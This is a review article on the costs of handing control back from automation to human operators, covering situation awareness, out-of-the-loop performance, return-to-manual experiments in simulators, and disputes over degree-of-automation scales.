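# Transition costs when automation hands control back to a human operator

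## What a handback is and what it can cost

An operator in the control room of a chemical plant may spend most of a shift watching a computer keep temperatures and pressures within their limits. Then a valve sticks, the computer cannot correct for it, and the operator has to run the process by hand. The operator knows the plant but has not touched its controls for hours. Before doing anything useful, the operator has to work out what the process is doing now, what the computer has already done about the fault and how long the process can continue in this state. A colleague who had been running the plant by hand since morning would already know most of that.

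A handback is the moment when automation stops doing all or part of a task and a person must take over. Pilots face one when an autopilot disconnects, drivers when a self-driving system reaches a stretch of road it cannot manage, and programmers when an AI agent (a system that uses a language model and tools to carry out multi-step tasks) stops halfway through a change to their code. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined handbacks since at least the early 1980s. They often find that, for a while afterward, the person is slower and makes more mistakes than someone who had been doing the task all along. The size and duration of this effect vary greatly from task to task.

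### The main terms

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching or ignoring automation are less able to take over its task. The loop is the control loop, in which a person looks at the state of a system, decides, acts, and sees what the action did. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes how people who only supervise this loop tend to respond later to a fault, may not know how to correct it, and may have forgotten the manual skills for doing so.

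Much of the research explains the problem through situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of the field uses, divides into three levels. Perception is picking up the facts, such as a high reading on a pressure gauge. Comprehension is understanding what the facts mean together, such as that the pressure is high because an outlet has closed. Projection is predicting what will happen next, such as a relief valve opening in about four minutes. Someone who returns to a process after an hour away may read every gauge correctly and still not know what caused the readings.

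*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 14 earlier reviews, reports the complaint that situation awareness is only a label for a mix of mental processes. The concept can also become circular, because if the only sign that an operator lost awareness is that they did the wrong thing, the loss can't explain the mistake. The concept is useful when someone measures awareness separately from performance.

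Degree of automation is the machine's share of a task, from gathering information to deciding and acting. Kaber and Endsley divide a control task into monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They define ten levels, from manual control to full automation, by whether the human, the computer or both perform each function. In batch processing, the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries them out. Under supervisory control, the computer does all of that and the person shares only in the monitoring. Two systems that both count as half automated can therefore leave the person with very different knowledge when the automation stops.

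### Four costs and how to measure them

The delay before the first action is the easiest cost to measure because timing it takes only a clock. Driving researchers record takeover time, the time from the request or event that calls for a takeover to the driver's first control action. Researchers who study office work and programming use resumption lag, the time from returning to an interrupted task to the first action on it.

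Kaber and Endsley timed recovery in a simulation in which thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In the trials with failures, the computer failed three times at random intervals, each time leaving the student in manual control for one minute. Students took longest to recover after the levels of automation at which they had been lining up targets in advance for the computer to process, and they also dealt with fewer targets in the manual minute. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the students thinking about future targets and overlooking the present state of the system, including the computer's failure.

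A fast first action can still be a bad one, so experimenters also measure how well the person controls the task afterwards. Return-to-manual performance is how well someone does a task unaided after a period with automation, and the automation deficit is the initial drop in performance when they resume manual control. Experimenters usually record deviations from a course, missed targets or errors per minute. They also need a comparison group that did the task by hand throughout, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of the handback from the difficulty of the task.

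*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) contrasts how experienced and novice operators move a process in a plant to a new setting. The experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, while the novice's output swings above and below it. An operator whose skill has faded may control the process like a novice. He then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections.

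The third cost, a wrong decision based on an outdated picture, can be much worse than a slow or clumsy start. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley described the crash of a Boeing 757 on its approach to Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered R into the flight computer, whose database linked R to a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The pilots didn't notice for more than a minute, then spent several more minutes trying to understand what had happened. They turned back towards their course without correcting for the altitude they had lost in the meantime, and were killed when the aircraft hit the ground. Endsley observed that they knew their altitude but that nothing indicates they knew how close the terrain was, which in her terms is perception without comprehension.

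Researchers freeze a simulation and question the operator to catch an outdated picture of the situation before it causes an accident. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops the scenario at a moment the operator cannot predict and asks what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Experts with full knowledge of the scenario supply the correct answers. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, a pilot trial of trauma care training, used 17 true-or-false items, with seven on perception, four on comprehension and six on projection. It froze the simulation at minutes 3, 7 and 11. Fixed times are convenient, but they weaken the method a little because participants who learn the pattern can prepare for the questions.

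An alternative to freezing the simulation is to leave it running and ask one question at a time, scoring both accuracy and speed. Operators can wait to answer until they have time, so the measurements tend to come from quiet moments. According to Moens and colleagues, freeze questions detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used the technique as designed, compared with 64 percent for questions asked while the simulation ran. These rates assume that the expected difference existed, so they are more favourable than the results of a test against known truth would be.

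Reviews disagree about whether freezing the scenario disturbs the work it is supposed to measure. Some report that it may harm performance and alter awareness. Another found no such harm in any of the 11 studies that checked for it, but found harm to performance or workload in six of 15 studies of the version that keeps the scenario running. There is less doubt about asking people to rate their own awareness. Their ratings mostly don't match their answers to factual questions, apparently because they rate their confidence and workload instead, and because they judge a run more favorably if it ended well.

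Fewer measures of situation awareness are practical outside the laboratory. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite the need to freeze the task as the reason to look for measures that don't interrupt the work, such as recordings of brain activity. Task performance alone is a poor substitute. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, so a person can perform badly despite good awareness, or well by luck despite poor awareness.

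The last cost is effort, which can't be measured by timing people or counting their errors if they keep performance steady after a handback by working much harder. Experimenters therefore ask people to rate their workload, often with the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire, or record heart rate and pupil size, though both also respond to stress and emotion. Bainbridge expected workload to rise after a takeover because operators have to make extra corrections for their own ineffective control. Workload can also be high before the handback. Endsley's talk cites research in which people rated the workload of pure monitoring as high.

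Poor awareness of the task and slow recovery after a handback need not occur together. At one level of automation in Kaber and Endsley's simulation, the human and computer drew up options together, and the computer selected among them and carried out its selection. Students at that level understood the state of the task better than students working by hand, but they were among the slowest to recover when the computer failed. The study tested awareness and recovery in separate trials, so the comparison does not show what the students knew at the moment of handback. It does rule out a simple rule that more automation always means less awareness and less awareness always means slower recovery.

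### Why people fall out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attribute the problem to lost skill and lost awareness. They trace the loss of awareness to lapses in vigilance and misplaced trust, to a shift from active to passive processing of information, and to changes in the feedback the operator gets.

Bainbridge, drawing on experiments from around 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Misplaced trust, which the literature calls complacency, is different because the person could pay attention but sees no need to. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the experiment that first showed it. Participants without pilot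 training tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored engines in a flight simulation. When they monitored the engines by hand, they detected more than 70 percent of the faults. When automation monitored the engines while they did the other two tasks, their detection of its failures fell substantially. It did not fall when watching the automation was their only task. This last result suggests that the drop depends on where people put their attention, rather than on automation simply making them drowsy.

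Operators' minds can also wander. In another simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots who had no interaction with the system thought more about unrelated matters as the level of automation rose, even though the automation had freed them to plan the flight ahead. It is unknown whether such mind wandering results from complacency or contributes to it.

Even an attentive supervisor may know less about a process than someone controlling it, because the supervisor processes information passively. A person in control has to predict the process, and each action tests the prediction. Bainbridge argued that this operator's working knowledge consists of conclusions and plans, with few raw readings, and takes time to build. Operators of manually run plants, she noted, may come in fifteen to thirty minutes before they take over to get a feel for the process, whereas operators get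 no such notice when a computer fails. Endsley and Kiris tested the idea with an automated adviser for a navigation task and judged the shift to passive processing the most likely reason for the loss of awareness they found.

Automation changes the feedback operators get, partly because of how it is designed. An automatic controller that corrects for a developing fault also hides it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot was unaware of the trouble until the autopilot gave out. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Even close monitoring of the flight path would have revealed little, because the path stayed normal until the autopilot gave out.

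Skill fades more slowly than attention, which can lapse within minutes, or a mental picture, which can go out of date within one flight. Experiments that last an hour or two can therefore show little about skill loss. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* takes up a further proposal, that operators lose the feeling that they are causing events. That feeling matters for responsibility, but its loss is harder to distinguish from passive processing than the other candidates are from one another.

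### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper made the loss of skill part of a wider argument about what designers leave for people to do. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, and is also expected to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Takeovers are then rare, and happen when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions. The operator ought to be more skilled and less burdened than average at that point. But skill comes from practice, and the automation has taken over the routine work that used to provide it.

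The supervisors of the first automated plants had once run such plants by hand and still had the skill, which later generations would never acquire. Those first plants may therefore have looked safer than they were. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may also require the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She also noted that simulators cannot be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of.

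Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and supports it with studies, but it does not measure how much skill operators lose, and some of the evidence it cites goes against the argument. In one study, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. In another, pilots using autopilot planned less deeply when outside conditions were abnormal and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Automation can help a person prepare for trouble if it takes over the right part of the work.

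Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by November 2016 and found her concerns as relevant as when she wrote. Later authors restate the core of her argument as the automation conundrum. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes a version in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and to intervene effectively as automation grows more reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to people who oversee AI agents.

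### Tasks that move on and tasks that wait

Bainbridge also asked what happens to the process while the operator is catching up. She wrote that the system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Other processes fall between these cases and can run for several minutes while a person works out what is wrong. Only an automatic response is fast enough when a failure unfolds within seconds.

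Handbacks differ in whether the task waits while the person catches up. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs five seconds to understand the road has travelled about 150 metres by then. Delay is dangerous in itself, and it also makes the other transition costs worse, since the driver has to act before fully understanding the situation. The important comparison is between the takeover time and the time budget, which is the time between the request to take over and the moment control is needed.

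Other tasks can wait while the person taking over catches up. A half-written report or half-changed code base stays as it was left, so a delay loses only working hours, and the person can read, test and ask questions before changing anything. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But the person can still act on an outdated understanding of the work. A document gives no warning when its new author has misunderstood it, so a mistaken belief about what is already finished can last for days and affect everything built on it.

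Whether work can wait during a handback depends on circumstances as well as on the kind of work. Work on a code base can wait unless colleagues keep changing the code or it runs a service that is down. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* discusses staff in remote call centres who have to step in when an autonomous vehicle meets a case it cannot handle. These operators have not been in the car, so they need time to build a picture of an unfamiliar place, and the delay is possibly hazardous. They can take that time if the vehicle has parked at the kerb, but the delay is riskier if it has stopped across a junction with traffic still moving around it.

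## A navigation adviser and a life-support simulator: how much was automated

Endsley and Kiris tested in 1995 whether people recover better from a computer failure if the computer had left more of the decisions to them. Participants made navigation decisions. One group worked without help, and the others had an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a choice. At the lowest level of automation, the system made a suggestion and the person decided. At the second, the system decided but needed the person's consent. At the third, it went ahead unless the person vetoed the decision, and at the highest, it decided alone. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

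People who had relied on the system took longer to make decisions after it failed. Endsley and Kiris found that slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, and that how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

Accounts of the experiment differ on which level of automation did the most harm. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) names the system that needed the person's consent, which is in the middle of the range. A 2014 meta-analysis, also involving Manzey and Onnasch, gives a rank correlation of −0.84 between degree of automation and recovery in the same experiment. With five levels, that value fits a decline towards full automation in which three levels tie, but not a low point in the middle. Designers who ask people to approve each decision, hoping to keep them involved,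 would need to know which account is right.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the likely cause, largely by ruling out other explanations. Participants with the expert system still knew the facts of the task but understood less well what those facts meant. If they had stopped watching, out of boredom or misplaced trust, they should have missed the facts as well. Workload also seems an unlikely explanation, because participants' ratings of it did not vary with the level of automation. The session was probably too short for them to lose skill.

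The case for passive processing rests on ruling out other explanations, but not all of them were considered. Slides from SA Technologies, the firm Endsley founded, list other ways in which automation lowers awareness, including a poor understanding of a complex system and changes to the displays. An expert system adds a recommendation to the display. A person who reads it first may look at the remaining facts only to see whether they fit, and so learn less from them. To separate this effect from passive processing, an experimenter would have to show two groups the same screen and let only one of them choose. Low awareness may also not be what slowed the decisions, because people who have not made a decision for a while may have to recall how to make it, which would slow them down even if they understood the situation perfectly. Passive processing remains a plausible explanation, but the experiment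 did not measure it directly.

### Making a choice and carrying it out

The navigation experiment varied how much of a decision the computer made. Endsley and Kaber later separated making the decision from carrying it out, in the experiment with thirty students and coloured boxes. Their main report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), concludes that people benefited most from a computer that carried out the task for them, but only while it was working. After a failure, people recovered less well if the computer had been doing that part of the task for them.

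In batch processing, one of the ten levels of automation, students queued targets for the computer. Kaber and Endsley found that they dealt with considerably more targets this way than by hand, but batch processing was also one of the two levels from which they recovered worst.

However, the computer carried out all the actions at seven of the ten levels, and students recovered worst from the two levels that used a queue. Losing the hands-on work may therefore harm recovery less than having a plan in mind for a machine that has just stopped. Both could contribute, since students also recovered better after picking targets one at a time than after the computer had followed its own strategies.

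When the computer selected among the options, students had a lower workload and understood the state of the task better, although their performance improved only slightly. In the navigation experiment, by contrast, letting the computer decide had reduced understanding. The results probably differ because of what else people had to do. The students always had more boxes than anyone could eliminate, so those who no longer had to select had more time to look. A navigator whose only job is to decide doesn't get this benefit from handing over the decision.

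Performance was worse when the student and the computer both drew up options than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suspect that the shared work overloaded the students.

### Repairing a life-support system

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch used a task in which operators had more to learn and could forget more. Their simulator, AutoCAMS 2.0, represents the life-support system of a remote space capsule. It automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor, and a warning light comes on. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60 seconds that the repair takes. If the order is wrong, the fault persists and the operator has to continue controlling the subsystem by hand. Operators have to click to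 see each reading, which appears for only ten seconds, so the experimenters could log exactly what each person had looked at.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. They learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on it. One group then worked without an aid throughout. The other three had aids that gave the same diagnosis but differed in what they did next.

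| Aid | Work left to the student | Mean time to the correct repair order | Mean time oxygen was out of range | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Planning and carrying out the response | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | Carrying out the response | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and their execution | Confirming | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

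The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each containing six faults that the experimenters had matched for type and difficulty. Everyone managed faults by hand in the first block, the three aided groups had their aids in the second to fourth, and everyone worked by hand again in the fifth. With the aids, students diagnosed almost every fault correctly, against 91 percent in the manual group. Repair orders came fastest with the most automated aid, even though its diagnoses were no better than those of the other two. Students using it accepted its diagnoses sooner and skipped some of the laborious checks on the hardest faults.

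Taking the aids away did not detectably harm diagnosis. All three groups chose the right repair about as often in the last block as in the first, and found it faster, probably because of practice. They had been checking the aids' diagnoses against the readings for two hours, which seems to have kept their knowledge of the system in use.

When controlling the oxygen by hand, however, the two groups that had carried out their own responses kept it within range much better in the last block than in the first. The group whose aid had carried out responses for them did slightly worse than at the start, and its workload ratings rose the most. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. They obtained a significant difference by pooling the two less automated groups and comparing them with the third.

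Most of that difference comes from the improvement in the other two groups. The third group had missed two hours of practice steering the system, so its automation deficit looks more like a skill that students never gained than one they lost. The last block followed a break, and each fault in it began afresh, so nobody had to take over a repair that the aid had half finished. After a sudden handback, students would also have had to catch up on the state of the system. Manzey and colleagues warn that a few hours in a laboratory may understate what happens at work over months or years.

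Not all of these experiments agreed. An earlier one by Lorenz and colleagues used essentially the same task and found that operators performed better on returning to manual control after using the most automated aid, which acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with that aid spent longer checking its diagnoses. But the aid always gave them a fixed interval for a veto, whereas operators with the other aid were under different time pressure, and practice effects were strong. The better performance may be due more to having time to check than to the degree of automation.

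### When the aid is wrong and nobody is told

When a computer stops working, the operator can see that someone has to take over, but a wrong answer gives no such warning. At the end of the fourth block, Manzey and colleagues added a seventh fault for which every aid offered a false diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the false diagnosis, while one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. The proportion who followed it did not differ reliably between aids, so leaving students more of the work gave them no measurable protection against bad advice.

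Eleven of the 18 had looked at every reading they needed to detect the error, but they had spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down markedly once the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

A second experiment examined what 88 engineering students took in when they used only the most automated aid. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

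Eleven students accepted the false diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four failed to recall all the readings.

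The mouse-click log and the questions together give more direct evidence of passive processing than the navigation experiment did. These students performed the checks without taking in the results. But there were only four of them, and memory may have affected their answers, because someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading as matching it.

Seeing the aid fail early helped students catch a later error. Two of the 44 who had seen a failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen an early error checked 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. After an early error, students' trust ratings recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept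 checking at almost the same rate. An operator who says they trust a system again may therefore still be watching it closely.

### What 18 experiments show together

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but to make matters worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because a higher tree falls harder. They had tested it in the 2014 meta-analysis, which covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

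The experiments measured too many different things to average in the usual way, and few reported effect sizes. The analysts therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties.

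| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the costs are less certain. The results for return-to-manual performance and awareness are significant only because the analysts used one-tailed tests in the direction they had predicted. Two-tailed tests would double both p values and put them above the usual threshold of 0.05.

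These coefficients also don't show how large a loss was. In the life-support experiment, students recovered equally well after losing either of the two less automated aids, and worse after losing the most automated one. Of the three pairs of aids, two show worse recovery with more automation and one is a tie, which gives a tau of −0.82. It would have been the same whether the students lost control of the oxygen for ten seconds longer or ten minutes longer. Manzey and colleagues had described the effect as weak.

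The method can miss a cost as well as exaggerate one. For Endsley and Kaber's thirty students, the correlation between degree of automation and recovery is 0.025, close to zero, although they report a clear loss. The loss was concentrated at two levels far apart on the scale, and a measure of steady trend cannot detect that pattern. The meta-analysis also records higher workload with more automation in this experiment, at +0.80, which is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's statement that workload was lower when the computer selected the options.

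The most specific conclusion of the meta-analysis is that the harm begins when the machine chooses an action as well as gathering and interpreting information. Six experiments compared aids on either side of that boundary. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with return-to-manual performance. The meta-analysis advises designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

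That advice may be sound, but the −0.90 is the average of only two experiments, both from Manzey's group, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. In one of the two, the life-support experiment, the boundary was in a different place. Students recovered as well when their aid recommended actions as when it only diagnosed the fault, but they recovered less well when it also carried out the actions. This agrees better with the 1999 result on the coloured boxes.

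### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that such evidence cannot guide the design of power stations or cockpits. They accept that the trade-off may predict how people do simple tasks after a few hours of training. But they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and behave too unpredictably for their behaviour to be derived from a scale of automation. They once thought otherwise, and in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a talk to Norwegian researchers, they traced their disillusionment to their own experiments. They listed a series of control-room studies from 1997 to 2004, most of them in the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project.

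They reported the four experiments with non-students separately. Two used military personnel, one of them on tasks outside the participants' expertise, and the others used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Most of the correlations were zero, but in one of the military experiments more automation was associated with worse routine performance. They also added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators and four levels of automated procedures, in which awareness increased with automation.

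Their table is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it appears. Only one of the five experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, has an entry for return-to-manual performance, and that entry is a zero. The table therefore contains a single result on what happens when a professional has to take a task back. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack write that participants in the same study detected more conflicts between aircraft by hand than with unreliable automation, which does not suggest that professionals are immune to the trade-off.

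Sarter and Schroeder gave airline pilots in a simulator one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified whether the wing or the tail had iced up, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit, and the loss was greater with the aid that recommended a response. This is the predicted trade-off in trained professionals. It does not appear in the table because the 2014 analysis counted return-to-manual performance only after a complete breakdown of the aid.

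After raising this objection, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) ran a direct test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it was predicted to fall. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as predicted.

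Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test their claim. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenarios a relief valve did not close, but the procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to continue without it. A more capable assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

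They also disputed the measure of awareness, which relied on operators' answers about how important various plant readings were. An experienced operator may know that a valve's position is critical without having followed events or knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, possibly too few to detect a difference, and it didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did get worse with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

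Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a null result is still informative, and said they suspected the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory. They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Experiments usually present a function that stops working or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. In a real plant or aircraft, a sound automatic system can go wrong because a sensor feeds it false data, or two automatic systems can work against each other.

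Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about return-to-manual performance, because a crew that keeps its assistant has not had the assistant's work handed back. But Jamieson and Skraaning have identified a real gap in any theory that covers only the breakdown of the automation itself. Such a theory leaves out faults in the plant that the automation cannot correct, such as a stuck valve in a chemical plant. The laboratory results show that automation can impair novices' performance within a single session. Nobody in this dispute has produced a good estimate of how much it impairs the performance of experienced crews, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open.

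The scale itself is also disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation. Several gave them up after some experience, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight computer in ways that do not fit a single scale. In 2014 a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked a workshop on automated drilling whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes. The life-support experiment suggests a reason. More automation left the students' diagnosis intact but affected their control of the oxygen, and a designer could not have used a single number for the degree of automation to predict which would be affected.

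### A recent test with almost nothing to catch up on

In 2025 Stasch and Mack reported a return-to-manual test that found no detectable difference in tracking error between people who had just taken over from automation and people who had been in control all along. Forty-eight people, about a quarter of them with flying experience, used a joystick to keep a moving cursor in the centre of a square while they also managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for faults. In one condition they tracked the cursor by hand throughout. In another, automation did the tracking but failed half the time, and they had to take over. Accounting for whether automation had been involved did not improve the statistical model of tracking error.

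When Stasch and Mack told participants to prioritize tracking because of simulated stormy weather, they tracked more accurately and had a smaller error in the first two seconds after a takeover, but they responded more slowly and had more misses on the other tasks. The experimenters had no matching two-second measurement from the manual condition, so they could have missed a very brief deficit.

The result does not refute the earlier ones, because the task was so different. Failures were so frequent that participants had good reason to stay ready. They could also get nearly everything they needed for their next movement from the cursor's position, whereas a student who takes over a failing oxygen supply has to know which valve is at fault and what state the tanks are in.

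## Resuming a targeting task: what the display showed

Most tasks are harder to resume than Stasch and Mack's cursor tracking, but a designer can choose how much of a task the operator sees while a computer is doing it. In *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) tested whether the design of the screen and controls affects how quickly people resume a task.

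The researchers worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory and were interested in adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during a task. An on-board computer would take over a fighter pilot's second task whenever the first became difficult, and return it once the pilot had time for both. The pilot might have to resume the second task many times in one flight.

The automation deficit after a handback can appear as slower or less accurate responses, or as stress and a feeling of not being in control. Earlier studies of manual control found a deficit in some cases but not in others. Ballas and colleagues looked for it in response times.

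### Two tasks on one screen

Twenty members of the laboratory's staff took part, two of them licensed pilots. In one window they used a joystick to keep a gunsight on a constantly moving enemy aircraft. In the other they judged radar contacts (fighters, other aircraft or missile sites on the ground). Each contact was black at first. As it came closer, a simulated sensor system coloured it red for hostile, blue for neutral or amber for unknown.

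Participants could confirm red and blue contacts from their colour alone, but they had to classify amber contacts from their behaviour. A fighter on a constant bearing was hostile, and one bearing away was neutral. Other aircraft were hostile at a speed of 800 and neutral at 300, and a missile site was hostile if its range covered the participant's path.

Whenever the target in the gunsight became harder to follow, the computer took over the contacts and the participant only tracked. When tracking became easier again, a buzzer sounded and the participant had to do both tasks. Several contacts changed colour at about that time, so the handback came at a busy moment.

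### Four versions of the contact task

Ballas and colleagues based their designs on a theory that Hutchins, Hollan and Norman developed in the mid-1980s. The theory gives two reasons why people may work better with objects on a screen than by typing commands about them. The first is semantic distance, the gap between what a person wants to do and what the system lets them express. For example, there is a gap if someone wants to delete every file whose name ends in "text" but no single command does it. The second is engagement, the sense of acting on the objects themselves instead of describing them to an intermediary. No earlier study had tried to separate the two.

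The experimenters combined two displays with two input devices and assigned five people to each combination. The graphical display resembled a radar screen, with a moving symbol for each contact. The tabular display gave each contact a numbered row with its type and the one figure needed to judge it, which the computer kept up to date. People with a touchscreen touched the contact and then a strip marked HOSTILE or NEUTRAL. People with a keypad pressed one key for hostile or neutral and another for the contact's number.

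Ballas and colleagues put considerable effort into the table, arranging its columns to suit eye movements and leaving out the contacts' positions because nobody needed them for the decisions. The table was good for judging contacts one at a time but gave little sense of the whole situation, which the graphical display also provided.

### The first decision against the seventh

The experimenters compared the time people took to make their first decision after the handback with the time they took to make their seventh, about a minute later. *Computational Modeling of Multimodal I/O in Simulated Cockpits* (Kieras, 2001), a report on later work with the same task, explains why they chose the seventh. The contacts came in two waves, and the seventh contact began the second wave. It was the same type as the first contact, and the next two contacts followed it at the same intervals as in the first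 wave. People were therefore about equally busy during both decisions, but by the seventh they had been back at the task for a while.

The automation deficit is the first response time minus the seventh. For the graphical display with a keypad, Kieras reports a deficit of 1,312 milliseconds, with response times measured from the contact's change of colour to the first key press.

| Display | Input | First decision | Seventh decision |
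|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical | Touchscreen | Fast | About as fast |
| Graphical | Keypad | Slow | Clearly faster |
| Table | Touchscreen | Slow | Clearly faster |
| Table | Keypad | Slow | Still slow |

Participants showed a clear deficit with the two mixed designs and virtually none with the graphical touchscreen. Twelve of them repeated the experiment four months later, after three minutes of retraining. In this repeat session, the deficit differed significantly between interfaces (F(3,8) = 11.9, p < 0.002). Ballas and colleagues report similar results from the first session, which included all twenty participants, but give no test statistic.

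People using the table with a keypad were slow at the start and still slow at the seventh contact, so subtracting one time from the other gives only a small deficit. A small difference can mean either that someone never fell behind or that they have yet to catch up. Ballas and colleagues mention a further analysis suggesting that users of this interface may still have had a deficit after a minute or so when contacts came quickly. A group that had judged the contacts by hand throughout would have been a better baseline.

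It is also unclear which action ended the response-time measurement. A keypad user's first press classified the contact as hostile or neutral, whereas a touchscreen user's first touch only selected the contact. If the comparison used the first action, as Kieras's figure does, touchscreen users could have responded before deciding how to classify the contact. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who used the touchscreen with the table had the same advantage and still showed a clear deficit.

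### Where the advantage disappeared

The four interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy when averaged over all decisions. People with the three initially slower designs made up time on the fourth to sixth contacts, which came during a lull.

The better display also depended on the decision. People had a smaller deficit when resuming classifications with the graphical display and when resuming simple confirmations with the table. This interaction was significant among the twenty participants (F(1,16) = 7.89, p < 0.02) and appeared again, more weakly, four months later. Ballas and colleagues had not predicted it. Their explanation is that a confirmation requires only one value, the colour, while a classification requires more complete information about the contact.

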